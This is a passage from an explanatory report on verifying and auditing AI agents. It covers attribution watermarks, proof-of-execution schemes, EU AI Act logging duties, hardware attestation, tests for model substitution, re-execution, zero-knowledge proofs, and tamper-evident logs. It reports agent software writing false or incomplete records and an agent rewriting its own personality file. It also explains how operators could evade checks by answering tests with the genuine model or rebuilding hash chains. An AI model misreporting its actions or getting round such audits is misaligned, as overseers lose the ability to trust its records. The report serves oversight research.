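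Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, but it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls would trigger about 12 false alarms, and the time people spend on them could easily cost more than the computing. Aegis records which component made a call more reliably than it records who set the task.

When logs are missing, the text that agents wrote can still hold some information about responsibility. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. Someone with the keys can later test which agent's bias best fits each stretch of text. In teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harsher test without any agent identifiers, its agent-level attribution accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2%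 for the alternatives.

That evidence might give an investigator a lead, but it is far too weak to justify blaming a company. The method also works only if the operator built the signal in beforehand, and it identifies who wrote a passage but not which tools anyone used. A field that left no trace cannot be recovered, and signing a log late doesn't show that it was intact before then.

The scanner, Aegis and the recovery method are the research group's own tools, and the group has not yet fully audited any deployed system. Commercial agents may keep better or worse records than the open-source projects. To make this easier to find out, Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" with short answers to six questions, including what happens when logs are missing. A clinic could ask for one before signing a contract.

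### Non-repudiation and proof of execution

In computer security, non-repudiation means that someone who sent or received a message can't later deny having done so. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) extends the idea from messages to experiments and then to agents. Somebody first sets a rule, called a designation, for which actions the record must cover, such as tool calls, file changes and messages. For each designated action, the record must link the agent that acted, the action's inputs and outputs, and its place in the order of events. Afterwards nobody, including the operator, can deny or change any of this without a checking program rejecting the record and locating the altered entry.

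Keita and Homan also address the missing fifth action by requiring completeness "by construction", which means the software must commit an entry to the record before it lets the action take effect. Instructing an agent to log its own actions doesn't qualify, because a bug or a dishonest operator could cause it to skip an entry.

The guarantee covers only what the hosting firm designates. If the firm designates only payments, the clinic patient's case will never appear in the record, because the agent refused to make a payment. To protect her, the firm would have to designate the agent's messages and its decisions to refuse. Keita and Homan also admit that someone who controls the operating system can deceive a software-only recorder, and the hosting firm controls the operating system on its own servers.

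Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, want the record to show that the agent had permission as well. They work for AlphaBitCore, a company that built a prototype of the system they describe. They represent a run as a contract C, which states what the agent may do, for whom and until when; a history of events T; and a replay context R, which holds the software versions, settings and saved inputs that someone would need to reconstruct the run. PoE(C, T, R) equals 1 only if the record is well formed and passes five checks:

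- The run started under a valid contract that nobody had revoked.
- A gateway, the program that allows or denies each action, allowed every action that had an effect, and each action stayed within the permitted scope.
- Nothing took effect after a denial.
- The events are in order and their signatures and hashes match.
- The saved versions, settings and inputs match the ones declared for each event.

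Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on how often an attacker could get a false record past these checks. Put simply,

P(false record passes) ≤ P(breaking the signatures or hashes) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

where ε₁ is the chance that an action escaped the record, ε₂ the chance that the agent used an input nobody declared, and ε₃ the chance that the recorder's clock ran out of order. The cryptographic term is tiny. The other three depend on how carefully people run the system, and Rhodes and Kang give no values for them. To keep ε₁ small, they let only one component hold the passwords needed to change anything, and it must get a sealed acknowledgement from the recorder before it acts. A leaked password would defeat this.

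The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run on a single machine, consistent with the Aegis result. The risk lies in the last three terms of the formula, which better cryptography does not affect.

The two proposals differ in who holds the keys. Keita and Homan give the signing key to an independent service that sees only hashes. Rhodes and Kang assume that the gateway's and recorder's keys are safe, but if the hosting firm holds both, an outsider must still trust the firm. Rhodes and Kang also acknowledge that if a contract permits harmful actions, a run that includes them will pass every check. If the clinic's contract lets the agent refuse refunds as it sees fit, a valid proof could accompany an unfair refusal.

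### Knowing that there is something to check

These definitions all assume that the checker knows which agent and which run to examine. The Philadelphia police knew neither when they received the false homicide tip. Chan and colleagues' earlier proposal covers this case better because it pairs real-time monitoring and activity logs with agent identifiers, marks showing that an AI agent was involved and, ideally, which one. For a request to an online service, the identifier could be a header, a line of data sent with the request. The police might have learned from it within minutes that the tip came from an AI model.

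An identifier could also link to an "agent card" with details such as the agent's tools, permissions and the organisations responsible for it. A regulator who received complaints about a scam could use the identifier to find the card and ask the operator to investigate. Dishonest operators have a reason to leave identifiers off, and users can often remove the watermarks that might serve as identifiers in images. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could refuse requests that lack certain guarantees, which would at least make anonymity inconvenient.

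Chan and colleagues want activity logs from the services an agent uses as well as from its operator. The services' logs would supply the separate count a checker needs. If the payment company's log shows 212 refunds for the clinic in March and the hosting firm's shows 209, the patient's lawyer has good reason to ask why the counts differ.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring systems and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The clinic's booking agent would probably not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its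 use.

The Article lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, which match people against a database. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, as aai-institute's *Record Keeping* explains, developers must decide what to log based on the risk assessment and the system's purpose. Two companies with similar hiring agents could therefore log quite different fields, and a checker might be able to tell whether an agent followed a rule about rejected applicants from only one company's logs.

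Coverage of the whole run is uncertain for the same reason. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply where people and AI work together, because many failures come from confused delegation or poor oversight. That is a reasonable reading of the Article's purpose, but its wording doesn't mention delegation or require a record of the chain of responsibility, apart from the names of the people who verify biometric matches.

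In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control. Providers are those that develop a system, or have it developed, and market it under their own name. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

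Six months of logs would have been enough for the Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip, which both came to light within three months, but may not be enough for slower harms. Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent whose bias becomes apparent only when someone looks at many companies' decisions together. By then, the early logs could be gone.

None of the three articles requires logs that resist alteration. *Article 14 at runtime*, which promotes an open-source logging tool, interprets Article 12 as requiring tamper-evident records "in practice". This is good engineering advice, but it isn't in Article 12, whose wording alone could allow a log that staff can edit. Technical standards might add the requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then,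 on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

The EU postponed these duties partly because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also cites delays in setting up national authorities. The logging rules were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Before December 2027, a company whose hiring agent keeps no logs is not in breach of Article 12.

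## Proving which system is running

Suppose a testing firm tries the clinic's agent on 1,000 made-up cancellations in February and finds that it follows the refund rule in 995 of them. The patient can rely on that result only if the same agent handled her cancellation in March. If the hosting firm has since switched to a cheaper model or rewritten the instructions, the result describes a system that is no longer running. A source code review or a formal proof also applies only to the version that was examined.

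Services do sometimes run a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. The study found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven failed a test that identifies a model by its characteristic answers, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the shadow services. A failed test is evidence of substitution, but it doesn't prove substitution or an intent to deceive.

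Honest companies can also end up running something different from what they advertise. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and went unnoticed for weeks. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) reports that some gateways, which pass requests on to several companies' models, cut long inputs to save money or fit their own limits. An agent that lost part of its instructions this way could behave quite differently even though it was using the advertised model.

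### What has to match

A checker has to identify at least five parts of an agent, because the model's name alone doesn't establish which agent is running. A hash is enough to identify most of these parts.

| Part | What identifies it | Who could change it after a test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights, in the numerical precision actually used | The developer, or an operator that runs the weights itself |
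| Agent software | Hash of the binary | The operator |
| Instructions | Hash of the text | The operator, the owner and sometimes the agent |
| Memory files | Hash at the start of each run | The agent, in the course of ordinary work |
| Tool permissions | Hash of the settings, plus any limits that other companies set | The operator, the owner, or an agent that can edit its own settings |

The weights and software may stay the same for weeks, but the memory changes whenever the agent makes a note. MJ Rathbun's software encouraged the agent to rewrite even its personality file. So the clinic's agent in March wouldn't exactly match the one in February, even if everyone had been honest. This problem will likely grow as memory becomes more common. *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, September 2026) announced a persistent memory layer for Google's protected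 cloud service.

One remedy is to keep the hash of each run's starting memory with the action record, so that anyone can later check the notes the hosting firm produces against it. Tests of limits that the agent can't edit, such as the £80 cap in its software, stay valid even if the notes change.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation relies on a processor with a secret key that the operator can't read. In outline, it works like this:

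1. The manufacturer gives each processor its own secret signing key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it. The processor stores these hashes, called the measurement, where later software can't overwrite them.
3. A client, such as the patient's phone, asks what is running. The processor signs the measurement together with an encryption key and a freshness code, which stops the operator from reusing an old answer.
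4. The client checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hashes of a published build.
5. If they match, the client encrypts its request with the key from the signed statement, so that only the attested machine can read it.

Without the last step, the operator could show the client one machine and answer from another. Apple says its devices' attestations contain hashes of the start-up software and operating system, the key, a freshness code and hardware identifiers.

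Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Its servers run only software that Apple has signed and that the attestation covers, and no one can load more software while they are running. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple records the measurements of all this software in a transparency log, a public list that Apple can add to but can't delete from without detection. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log.

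If Apple ran an unlisted version, users' devices would refuse to send it anything. Apple could list a harmful version, but the entry would stay in the log as evidence. Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of listing it, or sooner once an update is available. Devices may therefore send data to a release for weeks before any outsider has examined it. Apple publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so researchers have to study the rest as binaries. With all the source code and a reproducible build, they could start from code that is much easier to read.

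In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a design that uses Nvidia graphics chips, Intel processors and Google's own security chip. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest or careless manufacturer shouldn't be enough to defeat it. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the Google machines involved. The full protections were to arrive gradually over a summer preview. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Apple and Google also built open-source software for the host machines, so outsiders can inspect that code.

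To protect privacy, Private Cloud Compute deletes a user's data once it has answered the request, and it has no general-purpose logging. This would be awkward for the clinic's patient, because the system can show which software was running but keeps no record of what that software did with a particular request. An agent whose actions may be questioned later would need to do more, perhaps by sending the patient a signed record before deleting its own copy.

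Agents also complicate the measurement. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, Apple's security guide now covers an agent that coordinates tools across several servers, another that carries limited information from one request to the next, and settings that staff can change while a server is running. A hash taken at start-up provides little evidence about settings changed later unless the attestation covers those too.

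Attestation requires full cooperation from the operator, the chipmaker and whoever publishes the builds. If the hosting firm's agent sends its text to a model on another company's servers, the firm can attest only to its own software, and the model company has to attest to the rest.

The protection adds modest computing overhead. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without it. With 64 requests at a time, protection reduced the output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3%, and delayed the first token by 11 milliseconds. With a single request at a time, it reduced the output by about 15%. Operators need suitable chips, but more are becoming available. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on the first Google-designed AI chip with this kind of protection.

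Correctly attested software can still have flaws. In August 2026, *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that Apple had paid an outside researcher $150,000 for finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute. A skilled attacker with physical access to a machine may also defeat the hardware's protections, so a signed measurement is strong but not conclusive evidence.

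The client must also trust the manufacturer and the way the machines were set up. Apple has commissioned an independent audit of its process for preparing servers, which helps, but anyone relying on the audit must trust the auditor. Rival governments may trust neither the manufacturer nor the auditor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted chip suppliers among the severe security challenges. It also describes identifying which model and data a chip is using, when its owner is trying to disguise them, as an open problem.

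### Testing the answers

A checker can test a service without the operator's help by comparing its answers with those from a trusted copy of the advertised model. She sends both the same questions and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. She then compares two sets from the trusted copy to see how much difference arises by chance. If the service's answers differ from the trusted copy's by clearly more than that, the service is not running the same system.

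Simple tests of a model's answers don't reliably show which model is running. An operator can defeat the question "Which model are you?" by instructing the model to give another name. Cai and colleagues also tried to detect quantisation, a common way to save money by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. Earlier work had identified different models from their writing about 98% of the time, but when Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to tell quantised models from the originals, they were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. A broader statistical comparison did better on large models until the operator mixed in answers from the original model. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantised version, the test flagged the service about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

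*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a newer test that prompts a service for random digits or coin flips. No model's choices are truly random, and each is biased in its own way, such as by favouring certain numbers or avoiding repeats. A classifier learns these patterns from known models and scores the suspect service's answers. The method needs only the text of the answers, and it can often identify a substitute model and estimate how many requests go to it.

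To see how many questions such a test needs, suppose the hosting firm's model supplier sends a random 10% of requests to a cheaper model. The hosting firm runs 30 tests, and each one recognises the cheaper model perfectly whenever it answers. Each test has a 90% chance of reaching the advertised model and finding nothing wrong, so the chance that all 30 miss the swap is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042, or about 4%

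Real tests are less reliable. If a share ε of requests goes to the cheaper model and a test recognises it with probability *q*, all *n* tests miss it with probability (1 − εq)ⁿ. To keep that probability below δ, the checker needs about

n = ln(1/δ)/(εq)

tests. A test that recognises the cheaper model half the time therefore needs twice as many questions. A harder problem is that tests sometimes flag the genuine model by mistake. The table follows the same 10% swap as the assumptions become more realistic.

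| Chance of recognising the cheaper model | False hits on the genuine model | Hits needed to raise the alarm | Tests | Chance of missing the swap | Chance of accusing an honest service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1 | 30 | 4.2% | 0% |
| 50% | None | 1 | 30 | 21.5% | 0% |
| 50% | None | 1 | 60 | 4.6% | 0% |
| 50% | 1% | 1 | 60 | 2.6% | 45.3% |
| 50% | 1% | 5 | 150 | 5.5% | 1.8% |

Even a 1% rate of false hits makes it unsafe to accuse anybody based on one hit. The hosting firm would have to wait for several hits, which raises the number of tests needed from 30 to about 150. These would still take little compute, since each test is a short question.

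The experiments with IRIS show a similar gap. With commercial models, about 32 questions were typically enough to rank a service with a 10% swap as more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time. A practical version with a fixed limit on false alarms asked 80 questions and caught a 30% swap in 85% of cases on average, while wrongly flagging 1.7% of honest services. Those figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too alike to separate reliably. For closely related models, the number of questions needed can grow with the inverse square of the swapped share, so halving the share can quadruple the number of questions.

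A real difference may also have an innocent cause. When Zhang and colleagues compared companies that all offered the same open-weight model, IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of companies, because they had quantised the model or programmed their chips differently. A customer might reasonably accept some of these differences and object to others.

The arithmetic depends on the supplier swapping models at random. If it swaps them only when its servers are busy, 150 tests on a Sunday morning may miss the swaps, so the checker should run the tests at different times. An operator could also recognise the tests and answer them with the genuine model. The result applies only to the period of testing, a limit also noted in the study of shadow APIs.

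The main advantage of these tests is that the suspect service doesn't have to cooperate, but the checker does need access to a genuine copy of the model. They are more useful to a hosting firm checking its supplier than to the patient. The clinic's booking agent might well refuse to produce 80 random numbers, and if it did produce them, its instructions and memory would affect the results. Even a perfect estimate of how often the supplier swapped models wouldn't settle her case. If the supplier swapped the model for 10% of requests in March, she would know only that there was a 10% chance it had done so for any particular request of hers that month.

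### Running the request again

Re-execution can check a single request. The operator keeps the model's exact input text, the settings, and the seed, which is the starting number for the software's random choices. A checker with the same weights reruns the request and compares the outputs. On an ideal computer, they would be identical.

Computers round their numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into pieces, and how they split them depends on the chip, the software and the batch, meaning the other customers' requests that the chip is processing at the same time. The same request from the clinic can therefore produce slightly different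 scores on a quiet night and a busy afternoon.

The differences matter when two tokens have almost the same score. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing only the batch size altered the next token in two Llama models between 0.32% and 0.59% of the time, depending on the model and the task. At a rate of 0.4% per token, and treating the tokens as independent, a 200-token answer has about a 55% chance of changing somewhere (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰), and the rest of the answer may then diverge completely.

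Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one large model answered the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. When Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own copies of two small models on 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly. A checker who treated every mismatch as fraud would therefore accuse honest providers too.

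Engineers can force a model to give the same output every time. On fixed hardware, they can write the chip's programs so that the order of addition doesn't depend on the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that this means rewriting and maintaining much of that low-level code. It instead lets the model generate tokens quickly, replays them in a fixed arrangement, and releases them only after this check. *MarginGate* would save work by checking only the tokens at risk of changing.

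DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, tolerates the rounding. The checker feeds the operator's finished answer into her own copy of the model and asks, at every position, which token that copy would have chosen given everything before it. One odd token then can't throw off the rest of the comparison. Common software makes its random choices by adding noise *g* to each token's score *s* and picking the token with the highest total:

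z(i) = s(i) + T·g(i)

The seed fixes the noise, so both sides add the same numbers. DiFR then measures how far the operator's token falls short of the checker's:

gap = z(checker's token) − z(operator's token)

If the tokens match, the gap is zero. Suppose the checker's copy gives "refund" a total of 7.31 and "decline" 7.30, and the operator's agent wrote "decline". Rounding could easily cause that gap of 0.01. If the total for "decline" had been 4.00, the gap would be 3.31, which is much harder to explain as an innocent error.

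In tests on three open-weight models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest setups. By averaging the gaps, Karvonen and colleagues could detect a model quantised to four bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens, and on one model the basic method had trouble detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest comparison included several types of chip. So re-execution may reveal a crude swap from a single long reply, but it needs many replies to reveal a slight one.

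The operator has to keep the inputs and seeds but does almost no extra computing. The checker's copy can process a finished text several times faster than it could write one, and a few spot checks are enough to catch a persistent fault. The main obstacle is that the checker needs the weights, so outsiders can't check a closed model unless its developer lets them, perhaps by running the check inside protected hardware. Someone also has to keep the old weights. If the developer deleted them in May, no one could rerun the patient's March request in June.

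Even with the weights, a successful rerun shows only that the saved input leads to the recorded output, not that the hosting firm saved the true input. If the firm replaced the patient's email with an angrier one before anyone checked, the model might refuse the refund on every rerun. The checker also can't make the bank or the calendar respond as they did in March, so she has to work from saved replies.

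She also may not need an exact match. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that variation inside a model can be harmless if the results are equivalent for the process the model serves. For the clinic, two differently worded emails that both grant a £60 refund are the same result. If the agent grants the refund in half the reruns and refuses it in the rest, the variation matters because chance may have decided the patient's case.

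### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove a statement about secret information without revealing it. For a model, the developer first publishes a commitment *c*, which works like a hash and ties it to one set of weights *W*. After the model has answered an input *x* with an output *y*, the operator proves a statement of this form:

"I know weights W that match the commitment c, and running the model with W on x gives y."

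The operator's software turns the model's calculations into equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. The client can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model. Because a language model passes its numbers through a long series of similar layers, *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so many machines can work at once. The operator commits to the numbers at every boundary between layers, and the client checks that the layers join up and that *c* belongs to the announced model.

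This proof is close to what the patient would want from a closed model. It applies to one particular answer and, unlike attestation, doesn't depend on trusting a chipmaker. If the software picks tokens at random, the statement being proved has to cover the random seed as well.

The problem is the time needed to generate a proof, although it is falling. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days, assuming a separate proof for each token. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) reported that proving one pass over 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with a little over 1 billion parameters, and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Running such a model over 512 tokens normally takes less than a second.

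Long texts look like a bigger obstacle than large models. Proving time rose only about eightfold when the number of parameters rose about a hundredfold. But more than half the proving time for the smaller models went on one step of attention, in which the model compares the tokens in the text with one another. That step works on a grid with a row and a column for every token, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the size of the grid. If the same pattern held for an agent with a 50,000-token transcript, proving that step alone would take roughly three or four days, even for a model of around 1 billion parameters. Such a proof might make sense for one disputed payment but hardly for every booking.

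A client can check a proof of inference quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that it took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. The paper's own method commits to all the intermediate numbers in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along a path through the network, together with the weights on that path. The client can check these in about 12 milliseconds, but the proof is larger, at around 3.4 megabytes, and unlike a full zero-knowledge proof, it exposes some of the weights.

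Whoever runs the weights has to produce the proof, and the developer has to publish the commitment, so a hosting firm that rents a closed model can't do this alone. The proof covers only the model's calculation. It doesn't show that the input was genuine, that the agent software passed the output on unchanged, or that the payment service received the request the agent claims to have sent.

### The right system can do the wrong thing

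Even perfect proof of an agent's identity does not show whether it behaved acceptably. Baker and colleagues separate these questions in their plan for checking whether countries follow rules on large-scale AI. One task is to verify that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, and another is to verify that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. They add that someone must still work out whether those technical rules achieve the policy's goal.

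Like a proof of execution, a valid proof of identity does not show that a refusal was fair. The clinic's declared instructions might be to refuse every refund until the patient has asked three times. The patient would at least know that the refusal came from those instructions, which makes it harder for the hosting firm to blame a glitch.

Proof of identity also makes earlier tests useful. The testing firm found five mistakes in 1,000 cancellations. If the March agent matches the February one in every part that matters, the patient can estimate the chance of a mistake at about 0.5% for a case like those tested. She still needs a record of that day's run to find out whether the agent made a mistake in her case.

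## Keeping action records safe from alteration and omission

A record of the March run helps the patient only if nobody has rewritten it or left anything out. The hosting firm has an interest in what the record contains, and the firm's own software writes it, as is normal. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the agent software, and found none. Thirteen kept no such record, and the other three kept a log that the agent software wrote. Guidance tends to accept this arrangement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes developers responsible for building the logs and deployers responsible for protecting them from tampering.

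Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, it left replies out of the record for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs. Every record looked orderly, and Dai and colleagues found the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the agent software.

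Careful reading is a weak defence against altered or incomplete records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked readers to identify the altered copies. The best of three AI models identified 49% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. People voting in groups of three identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. When the software had left out one of the replies from the agent's model, neither of the two AI models tested could tell those records from complete ones.

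### Chains and signatures

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets software add lines to a file but not change or delete existing ones. This protects the records from bugs and careless employees, but the hosting firm administers the storage, so it can usually lift the restriction or replace the file with an edited copy.

A hash chain makes edits detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, which links them in order. Real hashes are too long to work out on paper, but a toy version with 97 possible values shows the principle:

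hash = (10 × link + refund) mod 97

Here "link" is the previous entry's hash, and "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the clinic's log holds four refund decisions, and the second was to refuse the patient a refund.

| Entry | Link | Refund | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | £45 | 45 |
| 2 | 45 | £0 | 62 |
| 3 | 62 | £80 | 21 |
| 4 | 21 | £30 | 46 |

In June the firm changes entry 2 to £60, so that it appears to have paid her. The hash of entry 2 becomes 510 mod 97 = 25, but entry 3 still contains 62, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

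A firm that controls the whole file can repair the break. It changes the link in entry 3 to 25, which changes that entry's hash to 39, and then changes the link in entry 4 to 39. Every link now matches. The only remaining trace is the final hash, which has changed from 46 to 32, and only someone who wrote down the 46 will notice.

The firm can make two other changes without repairing the chain. It can alter entry 4, because no later entry contains its hash, and it can delete entry 4, because the first three entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, notes the second weakness in that system's log. To make both changes detectable, someone outside the firm can keep a record of the number of entries (here 4) and the final hash (here 46).

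Halo-record, an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, sits inside an agent and adds a linked line to a log for each tool call, model call, data access or approval (Zorz, 2026, *Halo-record*). It hashes the raw details and keeps only a redacted summary. Because the operator could delete entries and rebuild the chain, an outside witness periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. The interval between these checks matters, because the operator can still rewrite anything logged since the last one. Kuan hopes to fund the project by hosting such a witness. So far, most users are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

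Digital signatures stop an intruder without the signing key from rebuilding the chain, but they don't stop a hosting firm that holds the key. They also don't guarantee that the signed entries are true.

Dai and colleagues tested the last point by adding a hash chain to the record kept by Aider, a coding agent, and then made Aider write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain correctly passed its check in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after Aider wrote them.

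### Transparency logs

Web browsers already depend on a stronger version of the outside witness. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement from a company called a certificate authority that a particular key belongs to the bank's website. If an authority makes a mistake or someone breaks into its systems, an impostor can get a certificate for the bank. Certificate Transparency doesn't prevent this, but it makes such certificates visible. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, specify its second version, which works roughly like this:

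1. The authority submits each new certificate to a public log.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits it to including the certificate.
3. The website shows the timestamp to browsers, which can refuse certificates that lack one.
4. Website owners, or monitoring services working for them, read the new entries and look for certificates nobody asked for.

This is a transparency log, like the one in which Apple lists its server software. Crosby and Wallach had earlier described the general arrangement in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Nobody trusts the party keeping the log, and auditors repeatedly challenge it to prove that old entries are still there.

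The log uses a Merkle tree to keep those proofs short. Its software hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, called the root. Laurie and colleagues give an example with seven entries. To prove that the fourth is in the log, the log supplies three hashes: that of the third entry, that of the first pair, and that of the last three entries together. The checker hashes the fourth entry, combines the result with the three hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the published root.

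Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels of pairing, so a proof of membership takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a plain hash chain, the checker might have to recompute a million links.

A similar proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose yesterday's root covered four entries and today's covers seven. The log supplies the single hash that covers the three new entries. If combining it with yesterday's root gives today's root, the first four entries are unchanged. For a log of about a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

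A dishonest log operator can still keep two versions of the log, one for the clinic and one for everyone else. Both would pass every check described so far. Laurie and colleagues concede that users therefore have to trust each log.

Independent witnesses are the usual answer to this problem. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a log's latest root only after checking that it extends every root the witness has signed before. Users can then require signatures from at least N of the M witnesses. Under that rule, users will accept two conflicting versions of the log only if at least 2N − M witnesses sign both. With 15 witnesses and a minimum of 10, at least five would have to be dishonest or badly broken. With a minimum of seven, both versions could get enough signatures without any witness signing both.

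Transparency.dev describes 15 small witness devices held by custodians around the world. All of them operate under the reputation of one team, so they are less independent than 15 witnesses backed by separate teams would be. Witnesses also don't read the log's entries, so someone else has to.

Transparency logs can easily go unchecked, as happened at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Between February 2024 and August 2025, one certificate authority issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public look-up service for website names. Cloudflare received its first warnings in the days before 4 September 2025, about a year and a half after the first certificate, according to its report *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Cloudflare runs transparency logs itself, and it admitted that its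 monitoring had failed, as iTnews reported in *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*.

Omissions are easier to prevent for certificates than for agents' actions. If an authority doesn't log a certificate, browsers that require a timestamp from the log will reject it, so the authority gains nothing by leaving it out. But an email or refund sent by the clinic's agent goes through even if no one logs it.

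### Where to put the signature

Log entries have to be signed before they are recorded, and the easiest place to do this is in the agent's own software. In Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent software carries out each tool call, signs a receipt for it, and gives the model the result with the receipt's number. The model doesn't have the signing key. If it reports three emails from a search it never ran, no receipt will match. This protects well against a model that makes things up, but not against the hosting firm, which has the key.

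The second option is a gateway that the operator runs between the agent and the outside world. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a draft internet standard, defines a signed record of which tool an agent asked for and whether the rules allowed it. According to *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the draft's first implementation signs on behalf of whoever operates the gateway. A gateway can record the attempts it blocks, which never reach an outside service.

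Figuera prefers the third option, in which the service that receives the request signs the receipt with its own key. The payment company handled the refund itself and has no particular reason to lie for the hosting firm.

| Who signs | What the signature guards against | Who can still falsify the record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | A model that invents tool results | The operator | Anything done outside that software |
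| The operator's gateway | Agent software that skips or changes entries | The operator | Anything that goes around the gateway |
| The receiving service | The agent and its operator | The service | Anything that never reached the service |

The last column matters to the patient because her agent never asked the payment company for a refund, which left the company with nothing to sign. The service that carried the refusal email could have signed a receipt for it.

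A gateway's records are more convincing if someone other than the operator controls its signing key. The signer's position matters mainly because it tends to determine who holds that key.

### Sello

Figuera's protocol, Sello, is the most complete design for receipts from the receiving service. It has four properties, and he explains what goes wrong without each of them:

- The receiving service signs. If the agent or its operator signed, either could forge the record.
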